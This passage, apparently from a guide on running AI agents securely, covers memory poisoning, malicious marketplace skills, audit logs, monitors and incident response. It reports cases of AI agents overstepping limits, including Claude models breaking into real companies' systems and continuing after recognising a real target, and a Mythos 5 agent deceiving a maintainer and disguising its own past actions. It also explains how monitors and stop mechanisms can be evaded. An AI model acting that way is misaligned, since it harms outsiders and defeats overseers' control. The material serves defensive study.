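Labels alone were nearly enough to stop the attacks on four of the models. But an operator who relied on them and switched from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Terra would have raised attack success from 1% to 15% without changing the memory system. Operators therefore have good reason to fix the model version and repeat the tests before changing it. With the enforced rule, 5% of attacks on Llama still succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, 15% succeeded.

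With the rule enforced and no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. The user had to answer one question for each legitimate fact from an outside document. Most of the models did worse when labels were shown but not enforced, because the harness then merged the user's own statements with outside notes on the same topic. The merged entry took the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date, so a cautious model kept asking for things the user had already told it.

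Motwani calls the attack figures a lower bound because the planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence. The defence's measured burden depends on the invented workload, where 15 of the 35 legitimate facts came from outside. A purchasing agent gets a far larger share of its facts from suppliers and would have to ask for confirmation more often, unless the firm let outside notes set some values, such as a quoted price, without it.

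Ranking memories from trusted sources higher avoids those questions but is hard to tune. Karunanidhi's product adds a bonus for a trusted source to a score for how closely a memory matches the question. At the default setting, the bonus could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 just by resembling the expected questions, so the defence had no measurable effect. A larger bonus raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most outside material was irrelevant. When the correct answers came from outside, the same setting pushed them all out of the results and accuracy fell to 4%.

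Expiry limits how long a planted note can stay in memory. In Motwani's system, notes from outside sources expired after 20 sessions, which also removed legitimate facts. A true memory can also go out of date. If the manager approves a supplier in January and withdraws the approval in March, the January note still passes a check of its origin. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies such records and concludes that binding a memory to its origin does not constrain it once somebody has revoked it. The harness has to check separately whether each memory is still in force.

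Another option is to stop the agent from editing its own files without approval. When Wang and colleagues told OpenClaw to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files, harmful changes fell from 87% of attempts to 5%. Legitimate changes also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13% depending on the model, because the agents could not tell the two apart and held back nearly everything. However, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that Hermes, an agent that saves more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory automatically, was easier to poison with every class of attack.

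### Learning without gaining permissions

An agent that learns may conclude that it should have more access. For example, it might notice that orders go faster when it corrects suppliers' bank details itself, and then give itself permission to do so. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes a design in which nothing the agent learns can widen its permissions.

The operator writes down the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and the most authority it may ever use. The harness computes a hash of this document at every start, so anyone can check that it has not changed. The agent's memory, skills and model may change freely, but they have no write access to the document or to the gate that enforces it. The gate allows or blocks each action based on its effect. For example, it might allow reading a secret and sending data to the internet, but it blocks a program that sends the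 secret out, because it classifies that as a third kind of effect. Widening the agent's permissions requires the operator's cryptographic signature, while narrowing them needs no approval.

Qin and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent ever exceeds its authority is at most the sum of the probabilities that the gate misjudges an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that somebody forges the hash or swaps the document behind it. None of these depends on what the agent has learned, however mistaken. But the first can be large. Of 32 attempts to fool the gate, a version that looked for forbidden names let through 75%, while one that followed each effect as the program ran let through none. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that building a sound checker for arbitrary commands remains unsolved.

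The rule would not prevent the payment to the fraudster, because the agent already had permission to pay suppliers and had only learned a false account number. It also would not stop permissions from building up over months if the operator signed each reasonable request, though it would leave a record of who agreed to each one.

### OpenClaw's defaults and add-ons

Many operators never change default settings, so a default can matter more than any rule in the manual. In early 2026, OpenClaw's control panel by default accepted connections from every network the computer was on, including the public internet. In February, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* reported 40,214 exposed installations, and control panels at about 42,900 internet addresses in 82 countries. It flagged 35.4% of the installations as vulnerable to a flaw that would let an attacker run programs on the machine. An attacker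 who took over such a machine would get the agent's stored credentials, its memory and its access to the owner's messages.

These counts are rough. SecurityScorecard sells security ratings, and it links 53,300 exposed installations to earlier breaches, which is more than its own total. Still, the scale is hard to dispute. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that exposure usually falls after a first scan as owners install fixes, but here it rose because new users arrived faster than owners installed fixes.

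The software changed its name twice, so the name on a control panel helps show whether its owner had updated. Of the panels that showed a name, 78% had one of the two older ones. The final name dates from 29 January, the day the developers fixed three serious flaws, so most of these installations probably lacked the fixes. Staying on one version protects an operator from unexpected changes, but someone has to be responsible for updating it.

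A second problem came from skills, which OpenClaw users share on a public marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). Most were presented as useful tools, such as video summarisers or cryptocurrency trackers, with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, and their share had fallen from 12% to 8%.

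ClawHub then began to scan skills automatically. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. One hid its harmful part in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. The count of five is far below 824, but includes only the skills that Unit 42 found and reported.

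Another of the five was disguised as a financial adviser. Whenever a user asked about money, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill, so pinning the skill's version and reviewing every line would not have kept its behaviour from changing. The operator would also have had to block its outbound access or refuse any add-on that loads instructions from elsewhere.

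A review by the agent's model would also miss some harmful skills, because their scripts can run without the model reading them. Wang and colleagues had the agent go through a safety checklist before each action. This cut the success rate of attacks through the identity files to 9%, but attacks through skills still succeeded 64% of the time.

### Anthropic's three incidents

A prompt can also be wrong about the machine the agent runs on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the consequences of one such error. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations.

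The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and involved the test environment of an outside company, Irregular. In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude that this was a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access. The models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

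| Model | Runs | What it broke into | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised this in all four runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A security company, through a malicious software package it had published | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
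| An internal research model | 1 | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published its package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To create the account this required, it needed an email address. It tried to get a phone number, failed to raise the money for one, and then found an email provider that did not require one. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later took the unfamiliar security certificates and the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was the security company's malware scanner, whose credentials Mythos 5 used to gain further access.

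Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its disclosure. Nolan (2026) interviewed Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security for *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*. Eriksen welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests in real time.

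In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, kept to the task, and pursued no goal of their own. A harness and operational failure explains why they went online and why they first mistook real systems for part of a simulation, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

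On 31 August Anthropic added two alignment failures to the operational one. The first was motivated reasoning, as the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do real harm to complete a narrow task. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. That case supports the revised view, because it shows that a false statement about access cannot be the whole explanation.

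Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass by cheating, contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model was more prone than Anthropic's public models to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in July. The research model stopped, but this is weak evidence that newer models are safer, because each model faced a different scenario and the research model ran only once.

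Anthropic's advice to state limits as instructions also applies to ordinary operators. Suppose the firm tests its purchasing agent with the line "The order system is in test mode". The line becomes false when somebody connects the live system, and the agent may then order 10,000 brackets as an experiment. The instruction "Do not place orders without approval" stays valid in both test and live use. Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. That is plausible for the first step, though a model that explains away evidence might also explain away an instruction. By its own account in August, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and the prompt should have been another.

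### Agents that nobody uses any more

A firm that replaces its purchasing agent may stop reading the old agent's reports without shutting it down. The old agent still runs on schedule, its refresh token still works, and suppliers still write to its mailbox. Because nobody is monitoring it, a successful prompt injection could go unnoticed for months. Some of the outdated OpenClaw installations may be trials abandoned in this way, although an external scan cannot distinguish them from neglected installations still in use.

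Deleting the software does not necessarily end its effects. Some of the early malicious skills on ClawHub set up scheduled jobs that, according to Unit 42, kept the connection to the attacker open even after the user removed the skill. A harmless agent can also leave programs running, as one did in the live study.

To retire the purchasing agent, the firm has to go through the same list that configures it, cancelling the schedules, revoking the tokens, deleting the rule that lets the identity server issue new certificates, and closing the accounts in the stock and order systems. Logins that the agent created on suppliers' portals are easy to miss because the only record of them may be in its notes, so the firm should read the notes before deleting them. The firm also has to decide whether the replacement agent may load the notes, because a false account number in them would carry over.

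A firm can do none of this if it does not know that the agent exists. Putting an owner's name and an end date on every agent's account would help, because access would then lapse unless somebody renewed it. Large developers also have to do this kind of clean-up. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to its model weights or customer data, and retired old infrastructure configurations.

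## Logs, audits and live monitoring

A firm that finds its old purchasing agent still running needs an audit log to find out what the agent has done since anyone last checked. An audit log is a lasting record of who did what, when and on whose authority. A log helps only after the event, so operators also use monitors, which are programs or models that watch an agent's actions and can block them or raise an alarm.

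### What a log entry has to contain

An ordinary server log might record that the purchasing account placed an order at 07:14. An investigator could find the order from this entry but not explain it, because the entry doesn't link the order to the manager's request or to the email the agent had just read. A fuller entry might look like this, with invented values.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which entry, and when? | No. 48,213, 3 March, 07:14:09 UTC |
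| Who acted? | Purchasing agent, instance 7f2, with its model release and harness build |
| On whose authority? | Purchasing manager, through a token for bracket orders up to £3,800, valid until 08:00 |
| With what input? | Standing instructions, version 12; stored note 881; supplier's email of 2 March, labelled "outside source"; a hash of each |
| What did it request? | 4,000 brackets from supplier 27 at £0.95 each |
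| Which check applied? | Order limit, passed; no human approval needed |
| To what effect? | Order system accepted order 5531 and committed £3,800 |
| Links | Hash of entry 48,212; hash of this entry |

The line recording the action's effect should come from the order system, because a request can fail and the agent's account can be wrong. The log entry contains the email's identifier and hash, and the email is stored separately.

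A long-running agent's log also needs entries for events that are not actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording each transfer of information between parts of the agent. When a summary replaces old messages, the record lists the identifiers and constraints that the summary kept and points to the full transcript. When the agent saves or merges notes, the record identifies the text they came from. An investigator could then trace a fraudster's account number from a payment back to an email, even if the merged note no longer mentioned the email. Some fields are less dependable than others because, in the proposed design, a model would judge how much authority a piece of text carries.

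The same paper cites a measurement that each event in a hash-chained log of actions takes about 48 microseconds of computing and 512 bytes of storage. A million events would take about 48 seconds and half a gigabyte, so these requirements do not explain why only 5% of the projects in Hu's study had tamper-evident logs.

### Hash chains

Someone who can edit a log can remove evidence from it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including each entry's hash in the next one:

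hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n)

Here H is the hash function, which gives a different result if any part of its input changes. If an intruder alters the supplier's name in entry 48,213, the stored hash no longer matches the content. If the intruder replaces that hash too, entry 48,214 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that recomputes the chain from its start and reports whether the first fault is a missing entry number, a wrong link or an altered entry.

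An intruder with full control of the log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. The firm therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the intruder cannot change it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, notes that the interval between copies determines how much recent history the operator could lose without noticing. If the firm saves a copy every hour at 9:00, 10:00 and so on, an intruder who arrives at 9:50 can rewrite everything logged since 9:00. The paper suggests saving a copy after every privileged action in high-risk work. Some systems put these copies on a public blockchain, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026).

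A hash chain does not reveal events that were never logged or entries that were false when written. If the harness fails to record an order, the remaining entries still form an intact chain, and a false entry gets a valid hash like any other. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in a harness's log of its own activity. The hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

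An auditor can use a signed, unbroken log to prove that an agent broke a rule, but not that it kept every rule. One authenticated order to an unapproved supplier, checked against a complete list of approvals, is enough to prove a violation. To prove compliance, the auditor needs independent records in which any violation would appear. The purchasing firm already has some, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices and the proxy's list of outbound connections. These would reveal a secret order, but they wouldn't reveal that the agent had mentioned a rival's price in a message to an approved supplier unless the proxy also kept the message.

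### Reconstructing a run

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce what it did, because the model's output is partly random. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how the provider's computers group and order their calculations can change a word, and every later step may then differ. The provider may also have withdrawn that release of the model, or the supplier's web page may have changed. Repeating the original tool calls could also place a second order.

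If the harness saved every model output and tool reply, an investigator can step through them without calling the model or the tools. This shows what happened but not why. To test whether a supplier's email caused the order for 10,000 brackets, the firm could recreate the situation in an isolated copy and run it a hundred times with the email and a hundred times without. If the large order appeared 60 times with the email and never without it, the email would almost certainly be the cause. The firm would need a record of the agent's other inputs to make this comparison fair.

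The evidence for one purchase may also be spread over the firm, the supplier, the email provider, the payment service and the model company. Their clocks may differ by a few seconds, which can make a reply appear earlier than the message it answers. These organisations may use different numbers for the same order and delete records at different times, and the supplier may not want to share a log that would help the firm claim a refund. Passing a transaction number along with every request would make the records easier to match, as would a common log format. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a draft internet standard for agent logs with hash chains and optional signatures. However, neither a shared transaction number nor a common format would oblige another organisation to hand over its records.

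### Privacy and the EU's logging duty

A log that holds all of an agent's input also holds suppliers' emails, staff details and perhaps passwords that somebody pasted into a message. Keeping the log helps investigators but creates a second store of sensitive data, which may outlast the original. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting protected fields, restricting access by role and keeping only what an investigation needs. Those needs are hard to predict, because a planted note may not cause harm for months.

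Deleting personal data from an ordinary hash chain would break it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by keeping the encrypted content outside the part that the chain covers. After the retention period, the system erases the content but keeps its hash and the decision, so the chain can still be verified. The firm could later prove that it allowed an order but could not reread the email behind it. Erasure may be incomplete, because if a plain hash covers something short, such as a phone number, anyone holding the hash can recover the number by trying every possibility until one matches.

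The EU's AI Act will make logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Providers and organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that buys brackets would probably fall outside these duties. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or independent copies, so a log could meet its requirements and still be easy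 to alter.

### Three kinds of monitor

A fixed rule checks an action against a condition written in advance. A statistical baseline compares the action with the normal behavior of the agent or similar agents. A model-based monitor reads the action and its context and assesses whether they fit the task.

| Monitor | What it sees in the purchasing example | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
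| Fixed rules | An order above £5,000 or a connection to an unlisted site | Two orders of £4,000, if no rule covers the total | Very little computing, but staff must write and update the rules |
| Statistical baseline | Forty orders on a day that usually has two | One ordinary-looking fraudulent payment, or a change slow enough to become normal | Little computing, but many alarms when the work changes |
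| Model-based monitor | An order that does not fit what the manager asked for | Harm with a plausible explanation, or actions that depend on facts it lacks | A model call and often several seconds for each check |

A baseline must be built from a period of normal behaviour. If an agent was already misbehaving in that period, the misbehaviour becomes part of the baseline. The baseline also goes out of date quickly when agents take on more work each month. A model-based monitor is itself exposed to prompt injection through the text it must read. An injection that works on the purchasing agent may also work on the monitor, especially if both use the same model.

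Developers now commonly use language models as monitors alongside network monitoring, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Some of these monitors read only an agent's tool calls and outputs, some read its written reasoning, and some read both. In tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the researchers found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

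### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000. If the agents also take ten harmful actions and the monitor catches nine, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Spending a minute on each alarm would take 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. Those people would soon expect every alarm to be false and check them less carefully, as people do when they get too many approval prompts.

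The monitor in this example is quite accurate, but most of its alarms are false because harmful actions are so rare. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but probably miss more harmful actions. Another option is to send the flagged actions to a second monitor. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 100 false alarms and eight real ones remain. Assuming independence is optimistic, since both monitors may flag the same unusual but honest order.

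Anthropic searched its old transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic checked those too, it found one more, which dated from January 2026 and brought the total to four. The model in that case was an early version of Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the wider, two-stage search that followed. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the four known incidents again and found no others as serious.

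That result is reassuring, though the reviewer was a Claude model and could share blind spots with the models it reviewed. Checking even one long record by hand is a large job. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lays out an agent's run on a timeline and links each label to the original text. The paper demonstrates the software on an evaluation that produced almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person roughly 650 hours to read at ordinary speed.

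### Token-Flow Firewall

Reviewing old transcripts can take weeks, but a monitor that blocks actions has to decide while the agent waits. A large model is often too slow and expensive to check everything, while fixed rules are fast but miss a lot. In *Token-Flow Firewall* (July 2026), Wang and colleagues present TokenWall, a system that combines the two with a small model running on the operator's own machine.

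Suppose the purchasing agent is about to save a supplier's new account number. TokenWall intercepts the text before it reaches stored memory and prepares a short record of where the text came from, where it is going, what permissions apply and what the owner asked for. It takes the owner's request only from trusted sources. Fixed rules stop obvious violations, such as a destructive command that nobody authorised. The small model then scores the remaining text for risk, how easily someone could exploit it, the likely impact and whether a rewrite would remove the danger. It also scores its own uncertainty. TokenWall can allow the text, rewrite it, ask the owner or block it, and it sends doubtful and high-impact cases to a larger model. If the small model fails to answer in time or in the right format, TokenWall blocks the action.

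Wang and colleagues tested TokenWall on an OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 88 attacks and 38 matching harmless cases from an existing benchmark. They used another model, GPT-5.5, to judge whether each attack could still take effect. The table compares TokenWall with a rule-based defence and with the strongest earlier defence, which uses a separate watcher.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks referred to a person | Average time per attack case |
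|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGuardrails (rules) | 45.5% | 0% | 0.67 seconds |
| ClawKeeper (watcher) | 14.7% | 69.3% | 64.3 seconds |
| TokenWall | 12.5% | 33.0% | 16.9 seconds |

In the 88 cases, 11 attacks succeeded against TokenWall and 13 against ClawKeeper, a difference that could easily be chance. TokenWall's savings in time and human attention are much clearer. The attack figures count every attack referred to a person as stopped. If people wrongly approved a quarter of those referrals, about 20% of attacks would get past TokenWall and 32% past ClawKeeper.

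TokenWall let 37 of the 38 harmless cases through without human review, and added an average of 0.69 seconds to each. With only 38 cases, the true false-alarm rate could be from well below 1% to about 14%. At the measured rate of 2.6%, a company with a million harmless actions a day would have 26,000 of them stopped.

The experiments also support using both models. Without the larger one, attack success rose to 20.4%. It rose to 28.4% when the small model gave decisions without scores, because TokenWall had less information for choosing which decisions to pass to the large model. Using a small model with 14 billion parameters instead of four billion reduced attack success to 9.7%. Sending everything to the large model stopped the most attacks, but the researchers considered the cost impractical.

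TokenWall assumes an attacker cannot take over the machine, alter the logs or act outside the agent's normal route. It does not cover credentials stolen elsewhere or an owner who approves a harmful action after an accurate warning. The attacks came from a benchmark, so the results do not show how TokenWall would perform against someone who had studied it and kept trying.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

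In July 2026, agents in an AISI test began to target real people without the involvement of an outside attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the evaluation, which compared two simulated networks where agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. Both choices were common in such tests.

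Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. Most were part of a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to get other people and AI systems to run harmful code. Agents in later runs found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, although AISI had meant the runs to be independent.

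On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there.

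The one-hour response to the alert was quick, but the behaviour had started up to three days earlier. AISI had no live monitor on the evaluation, and the traffic alert did not depend on anyone understanding what the agent was trying to do. If the agent had used an ordinary connection for everything, the alert might have come much later or not at all.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, and no agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. Harm was avoided partly because the maintainer rejected the code and a member of the public, who suspected it was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

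AISI gives several causes. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded the scope in runs where they had what they needed. The agents had not been told to avoid acting against outsiders online, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI had also continued to treat open internet access as an acceptable risk as the models became more capable.

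Outside experts emphasised different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to the phrase "going rogue", because people had built agents to hack and then placed them in permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that similar behaviour had appeared in several companies' models despite strong incentives to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that this incident and those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had different technical causes, but that nobody had been monitoring the agents. Martin's explanation is the most useful to an operator, who can add a monitor but cannot retrain the model. Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alarms, which did not always happen in the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

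AISI concluded that evaluators should have to justify internet access each time and limit it closely, monitor runs in real time with the ability to block actions, and design each test assuming that a capable model may go beyond its task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then reported on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, similarly warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, but it does not cover agents in ordinary business use.

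A monitor that takes an agent's reasoning at face value could classify a real attack as a harmless exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. A rule that blocked any message to an address outside the test network would have stopped such an attack whatever the agent believed.

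## Stopping an agent and repairing what it did

An alarm is useful only if somebody can then stop the agent, and killing its process is often not enough. A long-running agent keeps its state outside the process so that it can survive a crash. In a hosting design like Anthropic's, a new harness reads the log after a crash and continues from the last event. The system may treat a killed process as another crash, and the agent could resume within seconds.

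Suppose a fraudster emails the purchasing agent a false invoice for £3,800 that lists a new bank account number for a supplier the firm already uses. At 10:20 on Monday the agent has a sub-agent pay it. The agent then saves the account number in its notes, schedules a second payment for Friday and sends the number to a sister company's agent, which buys from the same supplier. At 11:05 a bookkeeper notices the payment, and an engineer kills the agent's process.

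| What remains | In this case | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | The payment sub-agent, running as a separate process | Stop every process started for the task |
| Schedules | Friday's payment and the daily start at seven | Cancel them in the scheduler, which runs outside the agent |
| Open sessions | A login on the supplier's portal | End the session from the portal's side |
| Issued tokens | A refresh token, and tokens the sub-agent got by exchange | Revoke each one, since revoking the first may not stop the others |
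| Created accounts | An account on a price-comparison site | Ask the site to close it |
| Stored notes | The fraudster's account number | Correct the notes and any copies |
| Messages to other agents | The number sent to the sister company | Send a correction, which the recipient has to act on |

These leftovers can also help another agent do harm, as they did in the AI Security Institute's July test.

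### The order of response

The main US guidance on such incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's preferred term for AI. The document lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It builds on NIST's general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, likewise told a NIST workshop in May that responding to AI incidents follows the same planning cycle, applied to new assets and failures.

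The purchasing firm should first pause the agent. Pausing its virtual machine preserves the contents of memory, including text that the harness has not yet written to a log, whereas killing the process destroys them. The firm also has to pause the sub-agents and the scheduler. Meanwhile, somebody should call the bank, because the chance of recovering the money falls quickly.

Next, the firm cuts the agent's network access at the gateway, which also stops any program that nobody knew was running. This does not cancel the agent's rights at other companies, because a payment service may accept a valid token from any machine. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the same workshop that containment must be based on what an agent has authority to do as well as where it is on the network. The firm has to revoke the agent's certificate and tokens and change its portal passwords, including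 any in its notes. This goes much faster if the firm has already listed them, and in slides for the workshop, Saul (2026) recommended cataloguing every role, key, service account and delegation token before an incident.

The agencies list evidence collection as a step before shutting down the unwanted activity, but a firm that is losing money will have to do both at once. An investigator should copy the notes before anyone corrects them, along with the logs, the fraudster's email and the paused machine's disk. The firm can safely remove what the agent left behind only after these copies are made. Searching every agent's memory for the false account number would show whether the purchasing agent had passed it to other agents inside the firm.

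The purchasing agent should not do this work itself. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warned that an agent can reach a wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. If told that the payment was a mistake, the agent might ask the fraudster for a refund or cancel valid orders with the real supplier.

In the recovery stage, the operator must verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. Restarting the agent with the same rights would leave it open to the same fraud. The firm could let it only look up prices at first, restore its right to order after a few days, and allow payments only to accounts that a person has confirmed by telephone.

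### What the firm can undo

The firm can undo an action if it controls the affected system and still has the earlier state. Otherwise it can only compensate, by taking a second action that offsets the first without erasing it.

| What the agent did | Can the firm undo it? | How it can compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved a false account number | Yes, from the log or a backup | Not needed |
| Scheduled Friday's payment | Yes, until Friday | Not needed |
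| Paid the fraudster | Only if the bank can stop or recall the transfer | Claim on its insurance, or bear the loss |
| Ordered brackets from a real supplier | Only if the supplier agrees | Pay a cancellation fee, or keep the brackets |
| Sent the false number to the sister company | No | Send a correction, and perhaps cover any loss |
| Told one supplier another's bid | No | Tell the supplier whose bid it disclosed |

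Removing the false account number and everything derived from it is safer than restoring the whole agent from Sunday's backup, provided the harness recorded where each note came from. A restore would revert the agent but not the outside world, so the agent would have no record of the genuine orders it placed on Monday morning and might place them again. The backup would also contain the false number if the fraudster had planted it the previous week.

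### Safe stopping points

Halting an agent halfway through a change can itself cause damage. Suppose the purchasing agent is replacing its password on a supplier's portal. If the engineer stops the agent after the portal has accepted the new password but before the vault has saved it, the firm loses access to the account. A halt while parts are being renumbered in the stock database could leave 400 of 1,000 parts under new numbers and the rest under old ones.

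A safe stopping point is a moment when no change is half finished, or when the records are good enough for someone to complete or reverse any change that is. Within one database, a transaction makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. No such transaction covers a portal, a vault and a bank, so engineers have to order the steps to limit the harm from an interruption. For example, if the harness saves the new password in the vault beside the old one before changing the password on the portal, the vault will hold a working password whenever the agent stops.

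A harness can also check for a stop request between steps and let the agent continue to the next safe point, with a deadline of perhaps 30 seconds. Engineers have to mark the safe points in the software. If the model chose them, an agent acting on a fraudster's instructions could keep going by repeatedly reporting that it hadn't reached one. If the alarm is about the step in progress, such as a payment, the harness should stop it immediately and let people sort out the half-finished work.

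Other systems may depend on the agent too. Saul's abstract for the workshop describes choosing between killing an agent mid-workflow, rolling back its model, and isolating a knowledge store that other systems still use. In the slides, Saul advises preparing one decision tree in advance that covers what the operator can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause.

### Fast shutdown and false alarms

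A person may take too long to stop an attack. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations facing automated intrusions, cites one security firm's finding that in 2025 criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of intrusions that another firm investigated, data theft began within 72 minutes. These figures are for criminals breaking in from outside, whereas a misled agent already has access and can make a payment in seconds. On 3 December, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wanted quicker containment when attackers use agents.

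But an automatic shutdown also acts on false alarms. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that stopping the agent prevents if it is, and C the cost of stopping the agent for nothing. Stopping it on every alarm is worthwhile on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

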